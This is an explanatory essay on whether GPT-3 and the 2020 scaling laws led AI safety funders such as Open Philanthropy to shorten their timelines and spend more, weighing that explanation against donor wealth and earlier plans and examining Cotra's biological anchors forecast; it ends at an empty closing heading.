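# GPT-3, the scaling hypothesis and AI safety funders' timelines, 2020–2022

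## The events of 2020–2022 and the explanations to be tested

AI safety is the field devoted to preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including global catastrophe. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers found that language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, improve predictably as they get bigger. Over the same period, many people who worried about AI came to expect very powerful systems sooner than they had before, and donors put more money into safety work.

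OpenAI's model GPT-3 may have led forecasters to shorten their timelines, and the shorter timelines may have led funders to give more. But some donors also became much richer in those years, and the largest funder had taken up AI risk well before GPT-3 existed.

### Terms

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, in the training run. A model with a billion parameters that trains on ten billion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Forecasters like training compute because they can put a price on it and project that price forward.

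Timelines are a person's or group's estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. People usually quote the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. But two people can share a median of 2050 while one thinks arrival by 2030 is nearly impossible and the other gives it a 10% chance. A funder may care more about the chance of early arrival than about the median.

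The timelines are usually for transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added more concrete tests, any one of which would probably be enough. One is AI that can do most of the full-time jobs that existed worldwide in 2016, unaided and for about what human workers cost. Another is AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to transform the world. A system could pass one of these tests while lacking many human abilities. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. It refers to changes as large as any in economic history, so a very successful product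 would fall far short.

### The funders

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder of the period. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and since November 2025 it has been called Coefficient Giving (2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019 and is funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, ranks second in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's grant databases. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled gifts from many donors, including Open Philanthropy, and made small grants, often to individuals. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. The Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation, lasted nine months. The foundation's money came mostly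 from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### The sequence

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. On 28 May OpenAI followed with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. The model could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, and the paper cited the January scaling laws as a reason to think this ability would also improve with size. Both papers were relevant to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that enlarging existing kinds of neural network is enough to produce far more general abilities.

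On 18 September Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a forecasting model on the online forum LessWrong and asked for comments. The model, known as biological anchors, estimates when transformative AI will arrive by comparing the compute it may need with biological quantities, such as the computation done by a human brain. Her median estimate was about 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view", so the funder did not necessarily act on her forecast.

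The AI company Anthropic started in 2021 and the smaller research company Conjecture in 2022, both with teams working on safety. Donors also made large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, including $15.6 million from an anonymous donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest research groups. The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and promised to give away at least $100 million that year. In August, Cotra published a revised median forecast of about 2040.

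On 10 November 2022 the Future Fund's staff resigned as FTX ran out of money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which soon set records for how fast it grew (History.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025).

### Four explanations

If GPT-3 led funders to shorten their timelines, and shorter timelines led them to spend more on AI, then a funder's staff should have shortened their timelines before raising their AI budget, and the funders who shortened them most should have raised it most. Each funder's AI spending should also have grown faster than its spending on other causes, since expecting transformative AI sooner gives a funder no reason to spend more on, for example, malaria nets. Funders should also have cited their timelines when explaining their decisions.

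Open Philanthropy had already reasoned in roughly this way. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Without that view, he added, AI would probably still be a focus area, but it would not rank so high. A funder who reasons this way has grounds to spend more when the chance rises. In his February 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote as an outsider that Open Philanthropy probably held the majority of the field's money, so its decisions mattered a great deal. Shorter timelines can be a reason to spend differently as well as to spend more. A funder who expects transformative AI in fifteen years may move money from doctoral scholarships to quicker projects without changing the total.

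GPT-3 could also have led funders to give more without changing their timelines. A donor who already expected transformative AI around 2040 might have learned nothing about timing from GPT-3, but seen for the first time a system on which safety researchers could run useful experiments. Another donor, with no view on timelines, might have found the demonstrations alarming. If so, giving should have risen even among funders whose forecasts didn't change. The money should have gone disproportionately to work on language models, with less for older, more theoretical research, and funders should have mentioned the model and its capabilities. Because the forecasting explanation also starts with GPT-3, the order of events will barely help distinguish the two. It would be more useful to find a funder who gave more with unchanged timelines, or one who revised timelines sharply without changing the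 budget.

The wealth explanation could hold even if AI had made no progress. People who have promised to give away most of a fortune tend to give more when the fortune grows. If this explains the grants, they should rise and fall with share and cryptocurrency prices, and every cause a donor supports should gain when prices rise. Donors should also talk about how much they have to give and how fast they can give it away. The Future Fund's opening announcement largely fits this pattern. FTX Future Fund (2022) invited proposals on AI, biological risks, better institutions, economic growth and relations between great powers, and said it might spend up to $1 billion that year, depending on how many outstanding projects it found. But wealth explains only how much donors can give, so something else must explain why they chose AI from a long list of causes.

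November 2022 offers an unusual check on this explanation because wealth and AI progress moved in opposite directions, which they seldom do so clearly. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's personal wealth had fallen by nearly 94%. Nothing had happened at the time to make powerful AI look further off. The two may not diverge again soon, because progress in AI makes donors who earned their money in AI both richer and more concerned about it. EA Funds now expects a wave of giving from such donors, and cites an estimate of $37–100 billion a year in intended donations.

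Finally, funders may have been carrying out plans they made before GPT-3 existed. Open Philanthropy dates its first report on AI risk to 2015 and explains that it began funding the area partly because it thought AI could be transformative. Karnofsky announced in a May 2016 post that AI risk would be a major priority that year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a $3.75 million award to MIRI in October 2017. Coefficient Giving now claims to have "jumpstarted" the field seven years before ChatGPT. The claim appears in an announcement meant partly to attract new donors, so Karnofsky's post, written at the time, is better evidence.

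If early plans explain the rise, AI safety grants should climb before 2020 and keep climbing at roughly the same pace through mid-2020. Much of the new money should go to renewals and expansions for existing grantees, and the stated reasons should repeat the arguments of 2016. A sharp acceleration after GPT-3 would count against this explanation, but a mild one would be weak evidence, because a young grant programme usually speeds up anyway as it hires staff and gets to know potential grantees.

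More than one of these explanations can be true, and the combination may differ between funders. For example, a donor might be rich because of cryptocurrency, interested in AI because of arguments from 2016, and in a hurry because of GPT-3.

### Why the order of dates does not settle the matter

A grant announced after GPT-3 came out may have been in progress before then. In an invented example, a foundation employee talks in November 2019 to a researcher who has seen early scaling results, and concludes that powerful AI is nearer than she had assumed. In February 2020 she asks a university group for a proposal. The group sends it in April, her colleagues review it, the lawyers agree terms, and the foundation announces the grant in September. Her request came three months before GPT-3's release in May, but anyone reading the public list of grants sees only that the grant came after GPT-3,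 and may well infer that the model prompted it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose she changes her mind in June 2020 because of GPT-3 but finds nobody suitable to fund. A group forms in 2021, applies, and receives its funding in 2022. A reader who looked for a jump in spending in late 2020 would find none and wrongly conclude that GPT-3 made no difference.

Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls working on the biological anchors report mainly from about May 2019 to about July 2020, so GPT-3 may have influenced the final stretch but cannot have prompted the project. The report's publication date is misleading because it fell four months after GPT-3, which makes the report look like a reaction. Alexander's essay adds to that impression by dating Open Philanthropy's request for the report to 2020. The date of the 2022 revision can mislead in a similar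 way. Cotra posted it in August 2022 but presents it as a catalogue of fairly gradual changes over two years, so some of the beliefs in it are older than the post.

Some people also hear of results before the public does. In the full text of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) credits discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei co-wrote both the scaling-laws paper and the GPT-3 paper, and Karnofsky had named him as a friend and adviser in 2016. This does not establish that Amodei passed on anything before publication, but it is unsafe to assume that Open Philanthropy's staff first learned of the GPT-3 results on 28 May 2020.

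People outside such circles often reacted to GPT-3 some time after the paper came out. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), a retrospective by an early advocate of the hypothesis, recalls that the paper went up "to no fanfare" and drew a good deal of scoffing. By that account, researchers began to treat the result as obvious only after about half a year, once people had spent months trying the model for themselves. A donor who responded to GPT-3 might therefore have done so in June 2020 or in early 2021.

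Grant dates are also imperfect evidence. Decisions took time even at the Future Fund, which set out to move quickly. Its open call drew about 1,700 applications and closed on 21 March 2022, and more than two weeks later applicants were still asking when they would hear. Large awards also combine several years of support in one entry. The 2017 MIRI grant covered three years, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an $11 million grant that Open Philanthropy awarded to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2021 to cover five. An announced grant may also never reach the recipient. When the Future Fund's staff resigned, they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

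Dates can still rule out some explanations. Grants made before 28 May 2020 cannot have been responses to the published GPT-3 paper, and those made before 30 November 2022 cannot have been responses to ChatGPT's release. Cotra's August 2022 post cannot have influenced grants made in 2020 or 2021, though the thinking behind it might have.

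## What the scaling laws and GPT-3 showed

In 2020, people looking for technical reasons to shorten their AI timelines could draw on two OpenAI papers. The scaling-laws paper came out in January, and the GPT-3 paper in May tested the scaling trend on a model 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Neither paper contains a forecast of transformative AI. Readers who drew one from them had to add their own steps to the argument, and they disagreed about whether one of those steps was sound.

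### The formulas

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers often state loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A model with a loss of 2 nats typically assigns the right token a probability of about 14%, and one with a loss of 1.78 nats about 17%.

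Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the kind of neural network behind the GPT models, and measured how the loss changed with their size and training. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The researchers also varied the shape of the networks (a few wide layers or many narrow ones) and found that it hardly mattered. An older design, the LSTM, did as well as the transformer near the start of a passage but fell behind further in.

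Size, data and compute made a large difference, and in each case the loss followed a power law. This means that multiplying the input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. The fitted formulas are:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and there is plenty of data
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens and the model is large
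- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is training compute, spent as efficiently as possible

Compute here is measured in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). The parameter count excludes the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors.

The exponents are small, so even modest improvements take large increases in scale. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times more compute cuts it by 29%, and halving it takes about a million times more. But the trend was very regular across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it levelling off at the largest amounts they tested.

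"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that loss would have to level off somewhere, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach zero loss. The paper's own formulas conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. Beyond that point, the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows, given how slowly the paper expected training data to grow. The loss at the crossing point would be about 1.7 nats, which the paper conjectured might be roughly the true unpredictability of text. It warned that the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper also had no theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them, and it left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks.

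The acknowledgements list Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra among those who discussed the work and commented on drafts. Cotra was already working on her forecasting model for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, so at least one person there probably knew about the scaling results before they came out.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens. Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or 3,650 petaflop/s-days, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is within a factor of three of the amount of compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail. The loss still stayed close to the predicted line over two further orders of magnitude of compute, though Brown and colleagues thought there might be a slight bend.

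They also tested the models in an unusual way. Researchers normally adapted a language model to each task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone. They put some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input, followed by a new case for it to complete. They called this few-shot learning, and compared it with giving one example or none. On most of the tests scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, and the benefit from extra examples often rose too. The results for the largest model were very uneven:

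| Test | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | Answer factual questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| SuperGLUE | A set of eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| RACE | Answer high-school English exam questions | 46.8% | 90.0% |
| QuAC | Answer questions in a dialogue | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

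The TriviaQA result is more impressive than it looks, because the earlier system could search a large collection of documents and GPT-3 could not. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

Some abilities appeared abruptly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 98.9% on two-digit subtraction and 80% on three-digit addition. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, so GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller model scored at chance and only GPT-3 began to do better. Loss fell smoothly as models grew, so a forecaster tracking only loss would have missed these jumps.

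People with no interest in benchmarks could also see the improvement. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 Americans per model to distinguish short news articles written by people from generated ones. Participants were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The paper describes several weaknesses in the work. A bug had left some test material in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated the effect, found it mostly negligible, and flagged the doubtful scores. They could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples it was given or recognised tasks it had seen in training. They also expected pure text prediction to reach its limits eventually, and suggested adding images or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

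According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well past GPT-3.

### From lower loss to general ability

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for going further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he began in 2020. He had expected the curve to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, because several models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not impressed him. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and the curve had not bent. He estimated that the training run had cost only about $5 million, so a company or government could easily afford a run 100 or 1,000 times larger.

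He then asks what a model must learn to keep lowering its loss. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5 bits, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, rather than picking "he" or "she" at random, saves less than 0.02 bits per character.

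People predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that the gap between good models and people must consist of things like understanding cause and effect, having common sense and understanding what other people are thinking, since a model needs these to predict the rare, difficult passages. A model that closed the gap could do any job that consists of writing text.

Nobody had designed GPT-3 to pick up tasks from examples, yet it did this much better than GPT-2, which had nearly the same architecture. Gwern takes this as a sign that new abilities come as by-products of scale, which leads him to the scaling hypothesis. He also points out that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains.

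The measurements support the claim that loss falls predictably, but they do not show that an affordable reduction in loss will produce general ability. Neither OpenAI paper identifies the loss at which a model begins to reason well, and a thousandfold increase in compute might only teach a model more names and phrases. Gwern raises this objection himself, writing that the necessary text might not exist or that the models might never get past surface detail. He answers "I don't know" to his own question about what a larger model would learn, but points out that the method had worked so far.

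Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, which is also what Kaplan's formula gives for a model of its size, so the loss fell by about a quarter. The correction helps his case, because he thought another thousandfold increase in compute would bring a smaller improvement than the last step had, and it would bring a slightly larger one, of about 28%.

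### The sceptics

A careful contemporary critic, the blogger nost, accepted nearly all of this. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nost agreed that loss would keep falling, possibly to the limit set by the unpredictability of text itself, and that a model which reached that limit would have a large share of human abilities. nost disagreed about how quickly this would happen. The scaling laws matter a great deal for the near future if a noticeably smarter model needs ten times more compute, but they are irrelevant if it needs 10¹⁰⁰ times more. The abilities people care about might all depend on the last small reduction in loss, which could require more compute than anyone could afford.

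Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2, but nost doubted that the tests could establish this. A few-shot score depends on whether the model can do the task and whether it can work out from the examples what the task is. Larger models improve at both, so a rising score may overstate the gain in ability. nost cited experiments by another blogger, janus, in which a clearly worded request with one example or none worked as well as many examples.

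In 2020 nost called GPT-3 a "disappointing paper", a view that *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's follow-up of May 2022, describes as the consensus at the time. nost's complaint was about the paper's methods. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model one five-hundredth of its size. On SuperGLUE, for example, GPT-3 scored 71.8 and BERT-Large 69.0. nost argued that either GPT-3 could do far more than the tests showed, or a 500-fold increase in size had improved performance very little. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-3, which saw 32 examples per task on SuperGLUE, while BERT-Large trained on 125,000 in all. But nost was right that the results left the size of the advance uncertain. By November 2021 nost had found a partial remedy, a method that made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size on the same tests.

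nost predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would take over all the routine work with text that one could imagine giving to GPT-3, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. The prediction about routine work has held up well. The one about reasoning was wrong: by 2026 AI systems built on language models were solving long-open problems in mathematics.

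That outcome doesn't fully vindicate Gwern either. Developers made the later models larger, but they also added reinforcement learning and had the models reason at length before answering, so it remains unclear how much simply enlarging GPT-3 would have achieved. In 2021, the published results were compatible with both views, so a funder who sided with nost was not ignoring the evidence.

### Turning a curve into a date

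To predict a year from a scaling law, a forecaster has to choose a target loss and then estimate when someone will be able to pay for the compute needed to reach it. For example, a calculation posted on LessWrong after GPT-3 came out starts from the formula that Brown and colleagues fitted to their own models, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, this gives a loss of 1.73. The calculation assumes that people would score about half that, or 0.86, and finds that reaching this loss would take about 2.2 million times the compute GPT-3 used.

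If GPT-3 cost $5 million, the larger model would have cost about $11 trillion in 2020, which the post rounds to $10 trillion. The post assumes that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halves every 16 months. At that rate, the cost would fall to $1 billion after a little over 13 halvings, or nearly 18 years, in about 2038.

The post also gives a date based on the assumption that the compute used in the largest training runs will keep doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in the preceding years. A 2.2-million-fold increase takes 21 doublings (22 in the post), or about six years, which gives a date of 2026. The same scaling law therefore leads to dates twelve years apart, depending on whether one expects spending to keep growing rapidly or to stop at $1 billion.

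The arithmetic is sound apart from the extra doubling. Small changes to the formula make little difference, much less than changes to the assumptions. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 instead of 0.048, for example, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute, which makes the 2038 date less than two years earlier.

The calculation extends the law across six more orders of magnitude, although Kaplan and colleagues had expected it to fail not far beyond GPT-3. If they were right that text has an unpredictability of about 1.7 nats, GPT-3 had nearly reached the limit and no model could get to 0.86. The figure for human performance was also a guess. Predicting the next token as well as a person is a strange test of transformative AI, because a program could pass it through superhuman memory for vocabulary and still be unable to run a laboratory.

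The 16-month figure is also shaky. It comes from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how quickly better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in recognising images. The figure doesn't measure progress in language models, and it leaves out changes in hardware prices. If those prices also fall tenfold every eight or nine years, which was Cotra's best guess at the time, the 2038 date becomes roughly 2032.

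Lukas Finnveden avoided the guess about human loss by using test scores. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, from December 2020, he plotted the scores of Brown's eight models against their loss, extended the lines, and used Kaplan's laws to estimate the compute each point would take. He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more compute than GPT-3, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more would be enough. That would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at the same prices, but he expected better software and hardware to bring it down to $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

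Finnveden thought a model with such scores could automate much customer service and research-assistant work, though probably not most of the economy. He compared his results with Cotra's draft model and found that the scores approached their maximum at about her median parameter count for transformative AI.

He also found that GPT-3 performed roughly as one would expect from the smaller models. Someone who already trusted the January formulas therefore had little reason to revise their timelines sharply in May. They learned that the trend had continued and that a company had been willing to pay for a much larger model. GPT-3 was much bigger news to people who had never heard of scaling laws or had expected the trend to level off. If shorter timelines drove funding, the best-informed funders may have started to change their funding before GPT-3 appeared.

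### What Chinchilla corrected

All these calculations relied on Kaplan and colleagues' account of how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. For every tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger and using only 1.9 times more data. OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3, which it trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was a mistake. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times more compute, a developer should make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger.

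Part of the error came from how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each training step. The learning rate normally falls towards zero by the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for most of their runs and read off losses along the way. Those intermediate losses were worse than a shorter run would have reached with its learning rate falling sooner, so extra data looked less useful than it was.

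Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, but on four times as much data. Chinchilla took less compute to run than Gopher, and it beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

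Researchers usually sum up the Chinchilla result as a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's compute to train a better model, with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Since the same compute could produce a better model than GPT-3, there was a reason to expect powerful models sooner.

But the new rule also made data more of a constraint. A model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens, and Finnveden had estimated that all of Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held little more than one trillion. Chinchilla didn't change the basic finding that loss falls predictably with compute, and it came too late to influence any grant made in 2020 or 2021.

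Gwern concluded in his follow-up that parameter counts would stop rising and that Google's PaLM would remain the largest model of its type. He expected that, for the next two years, the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. After ChatGPT, he called this his most important wrong prediction. He also suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a breakthrough.

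He had also misjudged the competition. In 2020 he doubted that many organisations would change course because of GPT-3. As late as October that year, no one outside OpenAI had published a standard model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and predated GPT-3. By May 2022 several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, and he was describing DeepMind and Google Brain as prioritising scaling. A forecaster who revised their timelines in 2022 could therefore cite both GPT-3 and the fact that several rich companies were now paying for further scaling.

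## The biological anchors model and its author's move from 2050 to 2040

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model was the best-known attempt of the period to use scaling results to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In August 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. Few of them trace back to GPT-3.

### The compute a transformative model would need

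Earlier forecasters, including Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000, which gave dates between about 2010 and 2030. Cotra explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that those forecasts left out the cost of finding the right program to run on such a computer. In machine learning, that search is the training run, and Cotra set out to estimate its cost.

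Her model gives the year in which a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single network whose copies, used everywhere, would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. That year is only a proxy for when AI transforms the economy. The change could come earlier if several specialised systems brought it about before any single model could, or later if a shortage of data held developers back after they could pay for the compute.

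Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A synapse fires about once a second, and he counted each firing as one to ten operations. The brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the activity inside each neuron would change the total much only if it took more than a thousand times as many operations as a synapse. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as many operations per second as the brain. She multiplied the brain's figure by about 100 because things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are compared with eyes. She then divided by ten because the model would not have to do everything a person can.

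Knowing the size of the model doesn't settle how much training it needs. Cotra used six estimates, the anchors of the title, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists them in a 2022 summary of her draft:

| Anchor | What training must match | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
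| Short horizon | A brain-like network, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
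| Evolution | The computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain does while growing up. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations, only three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised the estimate by a factor of 10,000, partly to allow for inefficient human designs and partly because AI systems had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm.

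Almost two-thirds of the weight falls on the three horizon anchors, which use the same formula:

training compute = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which for a reader is three or four words. The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is how much work a system must do before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a program playing StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first. A student who spends an hour on a hard problem before checking the answer has a horizon of an hour. At the extreme, natural selection has a horizon of years, because the feedback is whether an animal reproduced.

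Cotra's median model does 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and needs about 22 trillion data points. Training requires about 2 × 10²⁹ operations if each data point takes one second, about 8 × 10³² if it takes an hour, and about 7 × 10³⁶ if it takes a year. The time per data point, called the effective horizon length, therefore changes the total by more than seven powers of ten, and nobody had measured it for a transformative task. Cotra considered it the second most important number in the biological anchors model, after the brain's computing power.

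Cotra also relied on judgement to weight the anchors. When she gave them all equal weight, the median hardly moved, but the chances of arrival within five or ten years changed a good deal. She had also given less weight to any possibility in which transformative AI would already be cheap. She reasoned that if $1 million were enough, somebody would probably have built it already, but she made no deduction at $30 billion. People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that this ruled out their view in advance, and Cotra told Filan that it "sort of" did.

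### When a developer could pay for it

Three trends make the cost affordable. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation halves every two and a half years until it has fallen by a factor of a million, then levels off. Spending on the largest training run starts at about $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two to two and a half years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

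Suppose, for example, that transformative AI needs 3 × 10³⁴ operations, the centre of the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the training run would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. By 2045, the price of computation would have halved ten times, dividing the cost by about 1,000. Better algorithms would have halved it another ten times, leaving about $290 billion. Spending that doubles every two and a half years from $1 billion in 2025 reaches $256 billion in 2045, so someone could just about afford the run at around that time.

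The full model repeats this calculation across all the anchors, whose estimates of required compute span about 22 powers of ten. It puts the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

She paid special attention to 2036 because Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. The spreadsheet's estimate was about 20% by that year when she went through it with Filan. Her own was 15%, presumably lower because she thought the model overstated the chance of early arrival by ignoring obstacles such as regulation. Both figures support Karnofsky's claim, so the 2020 report gave Open Philanthropy a better argument for its existing timelines but little reason to shorten them.

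The near-term results depend heavily on spending. If developers were willing to spend $100 billion immediately instead of $1 billion, the chance of transformative AI within five years would rise from 3% to 10%. If spending doubled every year, the chance by 2036 would rise from 20% to 25%.

### What the 2020 model already included

Cotra worked on the report mainly from May 2019 to July 2020, and Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws midway through that period. The laws became her main source for estimating the number of data points needed to train a model, which she assumed would grow as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. She let the exponent vary widely because most of the evidence came from language models.

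GPT-3 arrived when Cotra's draft was nearly finished. When she posted it in September 2020, she said she had written most of it before July and had not fully worked in the comments since. In May 2021, she told Filan that GPT-3 corroborated the scaling laws by extending them to 175 billion parameters. A study of models that handle both images and text had corroborated them for another kind of data. She described all this as going "about as well as you might've hoped".

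Her later revision to 2040 is hard to treat as a reaction to GPT-3, because the GPT-3 paper had been public for nearly four months when she posted her median of 2050. By her own later account, the biological anchors model's results were close to her overall view at the time. If GPT-3 did move her to 2040, she was reconsidering a result she already knew.

### The size of the 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her new estimates were 15% by 2030, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050.

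She measured the change for 2036 with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Her odds rose from 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176, to 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.538, which is 3.05 times as high. By Bayes' rule, what she had learned since 2020, including conclusions she reached by thinking harder about old facts, must have been about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050, where she moved from 50% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5. She had revised the early part of her forecast much more than the later part, and she and her colleagues cared most about early arrival.

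### The reasons, in Cotra's order

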